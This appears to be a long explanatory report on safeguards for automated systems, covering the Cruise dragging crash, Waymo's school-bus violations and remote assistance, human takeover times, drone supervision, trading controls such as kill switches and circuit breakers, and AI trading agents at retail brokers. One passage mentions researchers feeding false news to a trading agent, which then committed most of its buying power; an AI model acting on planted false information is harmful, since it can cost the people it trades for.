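By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company omitted it from its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, said in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for filing a false record intended to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

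Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in 2023 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*). The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the first stop. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise ceased operations.

### What a fallback must still perceive

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath. The car should treat losing track of someone close to it as a reason to stay put, because a person who was a few feet away a second ago is probably still there. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay whenever the chance of a person underneath is above about 0.1 per cent. Koopman also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff, who in this case connected within five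 seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.

Better training alone is unlikely to solve this, because real examples are so rare. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, and according to NHTSA only five involved a collision. Simple signals such as wheel slip, a sudden jolt or images from a downward-facing camera could help, because they can indicate that something is under the car even when lidar shows nothing.

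Other fallbacks also need some minimum information about their surroundings. A car should check that it isn't on a railway crossing before it stops in its lane, and a drone must check for people below before it lands. The safeguards differ in how quickly they act, how harmful a false intervention is, and how much they depend on the perception whose errors they are meant to guard against.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Cost of a false intervention | Shared sensing |
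|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | Continuously | Slower traffic | Usually the same distance and speed estimates |
| Emergency braking | In the last seconds | Possible rear-end collision | Some or all of the same sensors, depending on the design |
| Weather and map limits | Minutes or hours ahead | Cancelled or slower trips | Little, if the data comes from outside the car |
| Pulling over | Over several seconds | Delay, plus the risk of moving | Almost everything used for normal driving |
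| Stopping in lane | Within a few seconds | Blocked lane, possible rear-end collision | Very little |
| Geofence | Seconds before the boundary | Interrupted flight | Usually the same position estimate |
| Return to home | Over minutes | Failed delivery | Usually the same position estimate |
| Parachute | Within about 2 seconds | Lost flight and uncontrolled drift | Little, if it has its own motion sensor |

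A false alarm that makes a car leave more space does almost no harm, so the following-distance rule can act on weak evidence. Emergency braking and parachutes require stronger evidence, which leaves them less time to work.

As with sensors, several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. In the simulation by Popov and colleagues, a late detection leads to an accident only if the planner and its safety monitors also mishandle the hazard. In the Cruise crash, the same tracking error delayed the braking and caused the collision software to reach a wrong result. The wheel-speed check worked because it did not use the tracking data.

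## Drivers, remote assistants and pilots as safeguards

When the automatic checks fail, the driver of a Level 2 or Level 3 car, a remote assistant who advises a robotaxi, or a pilot who oversees several drones may still be able to step in. They can help only if they notice the problem in time to act.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers needed 2.7 seconds on average to take control, though averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower while holding a phone and faster when the situation was urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a simulator study without emergencies, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured typical times of about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 for drivers who had been reading, and the slowest took nearly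 26 seconds.

These takeover times end when the driver first uses the controls, but it takes longer to drive well again. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

At 20 metres per second, a car covers 54 metres in 2.7 seconds. The table compares this 2.7-second average with some time limits from the earlier examples.

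| Situation | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m/s detects an obstacle 50 m ahead | 0.8 s to start braking | Very little, unless already alert |
| Level 3 car requests a takeover under UN Regulation 157 | Normally at least 10 s | Usually take over |
| Delivery drone's motors stop at 66 m | 3.7 s before it hits the ground | At best, release a parachute |
| Amazon drone hits a crane before the next one takes off | More than 7 minutes | Stop further launches |
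| Trading bot sends 1,000 orders a second | 2,700 orders in 2.7 s | Limit the loss afterwards |
| Trading bot holds shares for days | Hours | Check the news and reverse the trade |

A car can request a takeover only if its software detects a problem, so a missed pedestrian usually triggers no request. In Tesla's crashes, the visibility warnings came late and left drivers little time to react.

### Attention when automation is usually right

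People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car failed to avoid an object in its path. Although they were looking at the object, 21 of the drivers hit it, apparently because they expected the car to react. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road but did not prevent these crashes. The safety driver in Tempe, who was watching a television show, was even less likely to react in time.

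Better automation can therefore make its human supervisor less effective. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of them, leaving 10 uncorrected. If engineers cut the errors to 10 a year but the supervisor becomes less alert and misses half of them, 5 go uncorrected, so a tenfold reduction in errors only halves the number left uncorrected.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

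In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin in the autumn of 2025. According to the recall report on NHTSA's website, the fault was in the software that predicts what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August, the software could wrongly register a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on. This was mainly a prediction error, because the cars had responded to the buses correctly at first.

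Waymo's first known case of the defect was on 22 September. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the defect.

The school district had counted more illegal passes. Its letter of 20 November listed 19 since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since it took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. The delay can't explain the later passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

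The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the problem. Waymo refused and said its fixes had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

In early December the district supplied seven buses and a parking lot to help Waymo collect data, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo told FOX 7 that the session covered various light patterns and conditions. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said two or three more violations followed (*School Transportation News' Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Such a session can show how the lights look to a car's cameras, but it leaves out how other drivers behave on a busy road.

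NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that met an oncoming school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo followed.

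In this case, the remote assistant made the perception error after the car had already acted correctly. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading.

Whether Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers depends on how often each encountered a stopped school bus. By mid-January the district had cited Waymo 24 times, out of more than 7,000 citations to all drivers. Assuming those counts cover the same period, Waymo did worse than average if its cars made up less than about 0.3 per cent of the traffic meeting stopped buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo claims its record was better than theirs, and neither side gives enough data to check.

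The district's police also reported that about 98 per cent of drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. A human driver can learn from one fine, but every Waymo running the same software can repeat the same mistake. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses while it worked on a fix.

A Waymo passed another loading bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and its published findings were preliminary.

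On 6 November NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. An illegal pass of a school bus also leads to a citation only if someone records it, and many districts, unlike Austin, have no cameras on their buses.

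### What seven companies told the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. His office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of a fleet's safety record is due to its software and how much to its staff.

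Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of them are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not reported |
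| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most remote assistants only give advice, though Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. For advice, the signal delay matters less than the seconds a person needs to understand the scene. An extra tenth of a second makes almost no difference to a car waiting at a junction.

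Neither a slow connection nor a missing US licence seems likely to have contributed to the wrong answer in Austin, though the report raises both possibilities. The assistant was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so the answer was wrong even if the video was slightly delayed.

It makes a stronger criticism of another claim, made by all the companies, that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Waymo in Austin followed such advice. A car can reject advice that contradicts what it clearly perceives, but it mostly asks for help when its perception is uncertain, which is when it has the least basis for overruling the answer. When the question is about a school bus, the car could stay stopped until a second assistant agreed, which would mean a short wait.

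Remote assistants are also of little use in a sudden emergency. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants. His office announced a bill that would set standards for the assistants' location, delay and qualifications and require more reporting.

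### When hundreds of cars need help at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute, enough for each car to get help once every 21 minutes. This capacity is sufficient only if the requests are spread out over time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a confirmation request. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to congestion.

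*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were operating in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, said staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. It also said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

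A queue can grow this quickly even with reasonable staffing. Suppose 20 assistants serve the area and each request takes 30 seconds. At ten requests a minute, only five assistants are busy on average. If 400 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes for an answer. This was a common-cause failure, because the same power cut put out the traffic lights and overloaded the assistants who were supposed to help.

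The cars also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

The overload also affected emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed crews responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because stopping new trips did not clear the cars already in the road.

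City records probably understate the disruption because staff were too busy to log everything. The records also cannot fully separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and said it had trained more hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems, but it would not disclose its ratio of assistants to cars. It is also giving cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue of requests to assistants, but it removes a human check. This could make the cars less safe if assistants often corrected mistakes, and Waymo has not said how often they did.

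### One pilot and many drones

Under the FAA's standard rules for small drones, known as Part 107, one person may not pilot more than one drone at a time without a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, for largely automated flights beyond the operator's sight. These would let a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval have up to 100 active drones, and would let one person oversee several at once.

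Researchers estimate how many drones a person can supervise with a simple formula:

number of drones = 1 + (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time spent on each interaction).

If a drone can fly unattended for 9.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one pilot could supervise 20 drones. This calculation assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time and that the pilot understands each situation immediately.

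Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested those assumptions in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. When they included the time that drones spent waiting for attention, the predicted number of drones one pilot could control fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because the pilot failed to notice that a drone needed help. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the number fell by 36 per cent.

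In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker report a more optimistic result from a US military exercise. One commander completed missions with a swarm of about 100 drones and ground robots, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Commanding a swarm also means giving orders to groups, so the result does not show that one person could rescue 100 separate deliveries.

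A sudden storm could make many drones in a fleet need help at once, as the power cut did with Waymo's cars. If all 20 of a pilot's drones needed 30 seconds of attention at the same time, the last would wait 9.5 minutes. A drone cannot hover for long, so it needs to be able to land safely without the pilot.

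## Order limits, kill switches and trading halts

A trading bot can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, so markets rely mainly on automatic limits. An order must first pass checks at the trader's firm or broker. Exchanges then restrict the prices at which it can trade, and they halt all trading if the market falls severely.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

In the United States the main duty falls on brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created it in 2010 and requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to comply. Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, the broker's systems must reject orders that:

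- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- have a price or size outside set limits, either singly or over a short period
- appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial checks under its own control, so a customer cannot loosen them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule does not give figures for the limits and requires only that they be "appropriate".

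The duties have not changed recently. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* describes a 2025 notice that continued the existing record-keeping. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, updates its guidance to brokers each year. According to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, FINRA expects brokers to match their limits to their business and to document any changes they make during the day.

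The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard on algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, is more specific than the US rule. It requires firms to cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send, and to block orders priced outside a set range. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Like the US rule, it lets each firm choose the limits.

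Suppose a share costs $50, and a firm limits each order to $100,000 and its total position to $2 million. If a coding error turns an order for 1,000 shares into one for 10,000, the order limit blocks it. If the error instead makes the bot send the correct order repeatedly, each order is within the order limit, but the position limit stops the bot after 40 orders.

The position limit works only if it counts orders that have not yet traded. Otherwise, a bot that sends 1,000 orders of $50,000 each before the first trade report arrives could buy $50 million of shares. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

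### Loss limits and kill switches

A loss limit stops a bot once it has lost a set amount. The earlier bot made 1,000 trades a day, earning about $400 at 72 per cent accuracy and losing about $1,600 at 62 per cent. If its trades are independent, its daily result varies by about $300 either way. A loss limit of $1,000 would almost never stop the bot at 72 per cent accuracy, but would stop it after about 625 trades at 62 per cent.

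A loss limit is much weaker protection for a bot with one large position. If a share closes at $50 and opens the next morning at $40, a bot that held $100,000 of it at the close has lost $20,000 before the limit can take effect.

The calculation also needs correct prices and holdings. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their own records with those of exchanges, brokers and others, and to do so in real time when those parties supply real-time data. Such a comparison would have exposed the false account records that made one experimental agent keep selling shares.

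A kill switch cancels a trading system's open orders and stops it from sending more. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, on every exchange they use. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds that a single decision must be enough to do this. The EU rules for trading venues, as reproduced by Better Regulation, require exchanges to have their own kill switch and to limit how many orders each member can send per second.

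A kill switch can also make a firm's existing positions riskier. If a bot has bought $5 million of shares and is waiting to sell futures as a hedge, the switch cancels the futures order and leaves the firm with unhedged shares.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The cause was a faulty software installation, not a perception error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

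Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that activated it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

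The eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders to the market for each one. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the server. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would not have helped. Comparing the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered would have caught the error almost at once, but Knight had no such check at that point in its system.

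Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The table shows the estimated effect of a working limit, assuming that the positions grew steadily and that Knight would still have lost 7 per cent of their value.

| Automatic limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
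| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| None | Not reached | $460 million |

The true losses would probably have been lower, because small positions are cheaper to unwind. A block at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources. Even the loosest limit in the table would have prevented more than 90 per cent of the loss.

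Knight relied on people instead. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the open, but the screen they used did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

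RTS 6 now requires an alert within five seconds of an event such as unexpected trading. This shortens the delay, but a person must still respond unless the system blocks trading automatically. At Knight's average pace, the firm would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in those five seconds, and almost $300 million more if staff had then needed two minutes to stop the system.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

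Knight's orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. US exchanges have since introduced price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which prevent trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes.

| US control | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large-company shares above $3 | 5% either way | No trades outside the band |
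| Price band, most other shares above $3 | 10% either way | No trades outside the band |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Closed for the day |

Cheaper shares have wider price bands, and some bands double near the close. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. After 3:25 p.m., only a 20 per cent fall halts the whole market.

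Price bands stop sudden jumps but can allow a steady fall. If a share falls by 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5 per cent above the current price, so the share stays inside a 5 per cent band around that average. After half an hour it has fallen by 26 per cent without triggering a trading pause.

The EU has no single set of thresholds like these. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires each trading venue to have its own way of managing volatility, and policies for suspending members and cancelling trades.

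### Whether halts calm a market

A halt gives people time to check the news and buyers time to return. In the flash crash of May 2010, a five-second pause stopped the slide in futures. But traders who fear being locked in may sell before a halt begins and push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 is a warning about trading halts. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would lock traders in until the next day. On 7 January the index reached the first threshold within about a quarter of an hour, and it reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

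The first two US thresholds are 6 points apart, and the US record is better. The S&P 500 triggered the 7 per cent halt on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13 per cent threshold. It kept falling after some of the halts, closing down 9.5 per cent on 12 March and 12 per cent on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how the market would have moved on those four days without halts.

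Studies of individual stocks offer more data. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined prices at five-minute intervals in Taiwan, where shares could then move by at most 7 per cent a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak. This supports a magnet effect for rises more than for panic selling. The result also may not apply to short pauses, which differ from daily limits.

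In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues used a mathematical model to isolate the effect of a trading halt. In their model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that they fall far enough to trigger one. The result depends on how the model's investors trade, but it shows that this "magnet effect" can occur without irrational panic.

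Many separate pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. The pauses made it harder to compare a fund's price with the value of its holdings, and some funds traded far below that value.

Overall, the evidence against thresholds set close together is stronger than the evidence that well-spaced halts calm markets.

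### Why a normal-sized mistake gets through

All these controls test whether an order or a price move is abnormal. None tests whether the belief behind the order is true. When Wang and Saxena fed false news to a trading agent, it committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. An order of that size for a large company's shares would pass every check:

- its price is close to the market price
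- its value is small, and the account can pay for it
- it is a single order, so no duplicate check or message limit applies
- it hardly moves the share price, so it stays within the price band.

A loss limit could act after the price had moved against the agent. A lower cap on each trade would reduce the loss even if the error went undetected. If the share price fell by 3 per cent, a $16,000 purchase would lose $480, while a $2,000 purchase would lose $60. The cap would also reduce the profit from trades on true news by the same proportion.

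Limits on individual accounts also don't restrict the combined orders of many agents. If 10,000 agents bought on the same false headline, they would place $160 million of orders, with each agent staying within its own limit. Price bands might then slow the move. Market-wide halts would have made no difference in the earlier cases. The false tweet about the White House moved the S&P 500 by only about 1 per cent, and the false tariff headline in April 2025 made the index rise, whereas only falls trigger these halts.

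### Crypto venues without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate venues, with no common price bands or market-wide halt. The US market access rule covers only securities, so it generally does not apply to Bitcoin. Some venues have their own limits, but when one stops trading, the others can continue. A bot may then be unable to sell on the halted venue while the price collapses elsewhere.

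On 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, crypto trading venues forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours. On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market price, so its software treated some of them as short of funds and sold their positions. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar failures.

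That mistake did not require a neural network. The software acted correctly on a real price from one venue, but that price was a poor measure of the token's value. A valuation based on several venues would have reduced the error, and a trading pause across venues might have given traders time to close the price gap.

### AI agents in retail accounts

An order from an AI agent must still pass through a broker bound by the market access rule before it reaches a US stock exchange. The rule protects the broker and the market from excessive exposure, but a customer can lose everything without breaching it. Further protection for the customer depends largely on the broker.

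| Broker | When the customer approves trades | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Before every order | The AI can only draft instructions |
| Robinhood | Before every trade by default, but the customer can turn this off | Separate account, optional cap on trade size |
| Public | Once, when activating the agent | Conditions in the customer's own instructions |

Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* states that "instructions never become orders automatically". This gives the customer a chance to notice a strange order, but a customer who has read the same false headline as the AI may well approve it.

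Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* allows much more automation. Once a customer has activated an agent, Public neither warns them before a trade nor waits for confirmation. A trade can depend on news or market data from outside suppliers, and the customer bears the loss if that data is wrong, even though they have little chance to catch the error before the trade.

Robinhood has moved from opt-in manual approvals, described in its May launch statement (Robinhood, 2026), to approvals that are on by default, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. The consumer-finance site Finder reports that these approvals are still rolling out. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in its own account.

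The separate account is a strong limit for an agent that buys shares with cash, because the agent can lose only the money in the account. At first, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* allowed only such trades. Finder reports that agents can now also trade options and crypto, and Robinhood warns that losses on some complex options can exceed the original investment.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can also limit how much an agent trades at a time. A cap on each trade does not limit how often the agent trades. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an early version, allowed automated tasks to run every minute. An agent that traded $500 each minute of a 6.5-hour session would trade $195,000 in a day. If each trade cost 4 basis points and the agent's forecasts were no better than chance, it would lose about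 $78 a day, or 1.6 per cent of a $5,000 account.

Under the same test agreement, switching an agent off stops new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. To get the effect of a professional kill switch, a customer would have to cancel those orders separately. The terms for ordinary customers may differ.

Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for these agents, and Robinhood was rolling out its own built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

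In June 2026, seven members of Congress led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC to ask whether it had required or recommended any limits on these agents' funding, positions or order size. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on false information or social media rumours.

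## What incident records and regulators can show

Nobody publishes a count of the injuries that perception errors cause. The nearest measure is the crash rate of driverless cars, which includes crashes from any cause. Only one major robotaxi company releases the mileage needed to calculate it. Drones and trading bots have no comparable public rate.

### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

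| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

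The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo had about 3, and human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human estimate is right, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

The any-injury result assumes that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day. Because its human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, it shows that Waymo does better than the average driver but does not establish that it does better than a careful one.

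Waymo has an interest in these results, although it publishes the underlying data and academic journals have reviewed its methods. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an outside check by the insurer-funded institute that tested automatic braking at night. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

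With 64 crashes, the 68 per cent reduction is uncertain by about 8 points either way from chance alone. The researchers' judgements about which crashes to keep add to that uncertainty, and they still relied on Waymo for the mileage. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's own data show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right because they cover different years and kinds of crash, so the size of the measured benefit depends on what researchers count.

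The institute's results also bear on needless braking. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often. If Waymos often braked hard for false alarms, they would probably be hit from behind much more often than this.

### Tesla's robotaxis

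Tesla began running robotaxis without safety monitors in January 2026. In July, its AI chief said they had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the company's reports to NHTSA, so Tesla's claim depends on what it considers notable.

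By the end of September the blog had counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. That is about three times the human rate of 4.06, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Tesla's reports include minor bumps that a person would not report to the police. IIHS judged only 22 per cent of the crashes in its sample serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate, but if half of its crashes were that serious, the rate would be 6, above it. The true share could well be above 22 per cent, because since 2025 companies no longer have to report some of the most minor crashes. The available data therefore support neither the blog's title nor a claim that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

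An earlier estimate has the same weakness. Gizmodo's *Tesla robotaxis reportedly crashing at a rate thats 4x higher than humans* relayed an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes while most of the cars still carried safety monitors. The comparison used Tesla's own figure for how often human drivers have minor crashes, which may follow a different definition.

In three of the 24 crashes, according to Motorhead, a remote operator was driving the car, although Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. The car had usually stopped or become stuck first, possibly because of a perception error, but the operator then caused the crash.

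Even less is known about the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals that entered service in Austin on 3 September. It had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour, while the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board. The Cybercab's crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage.

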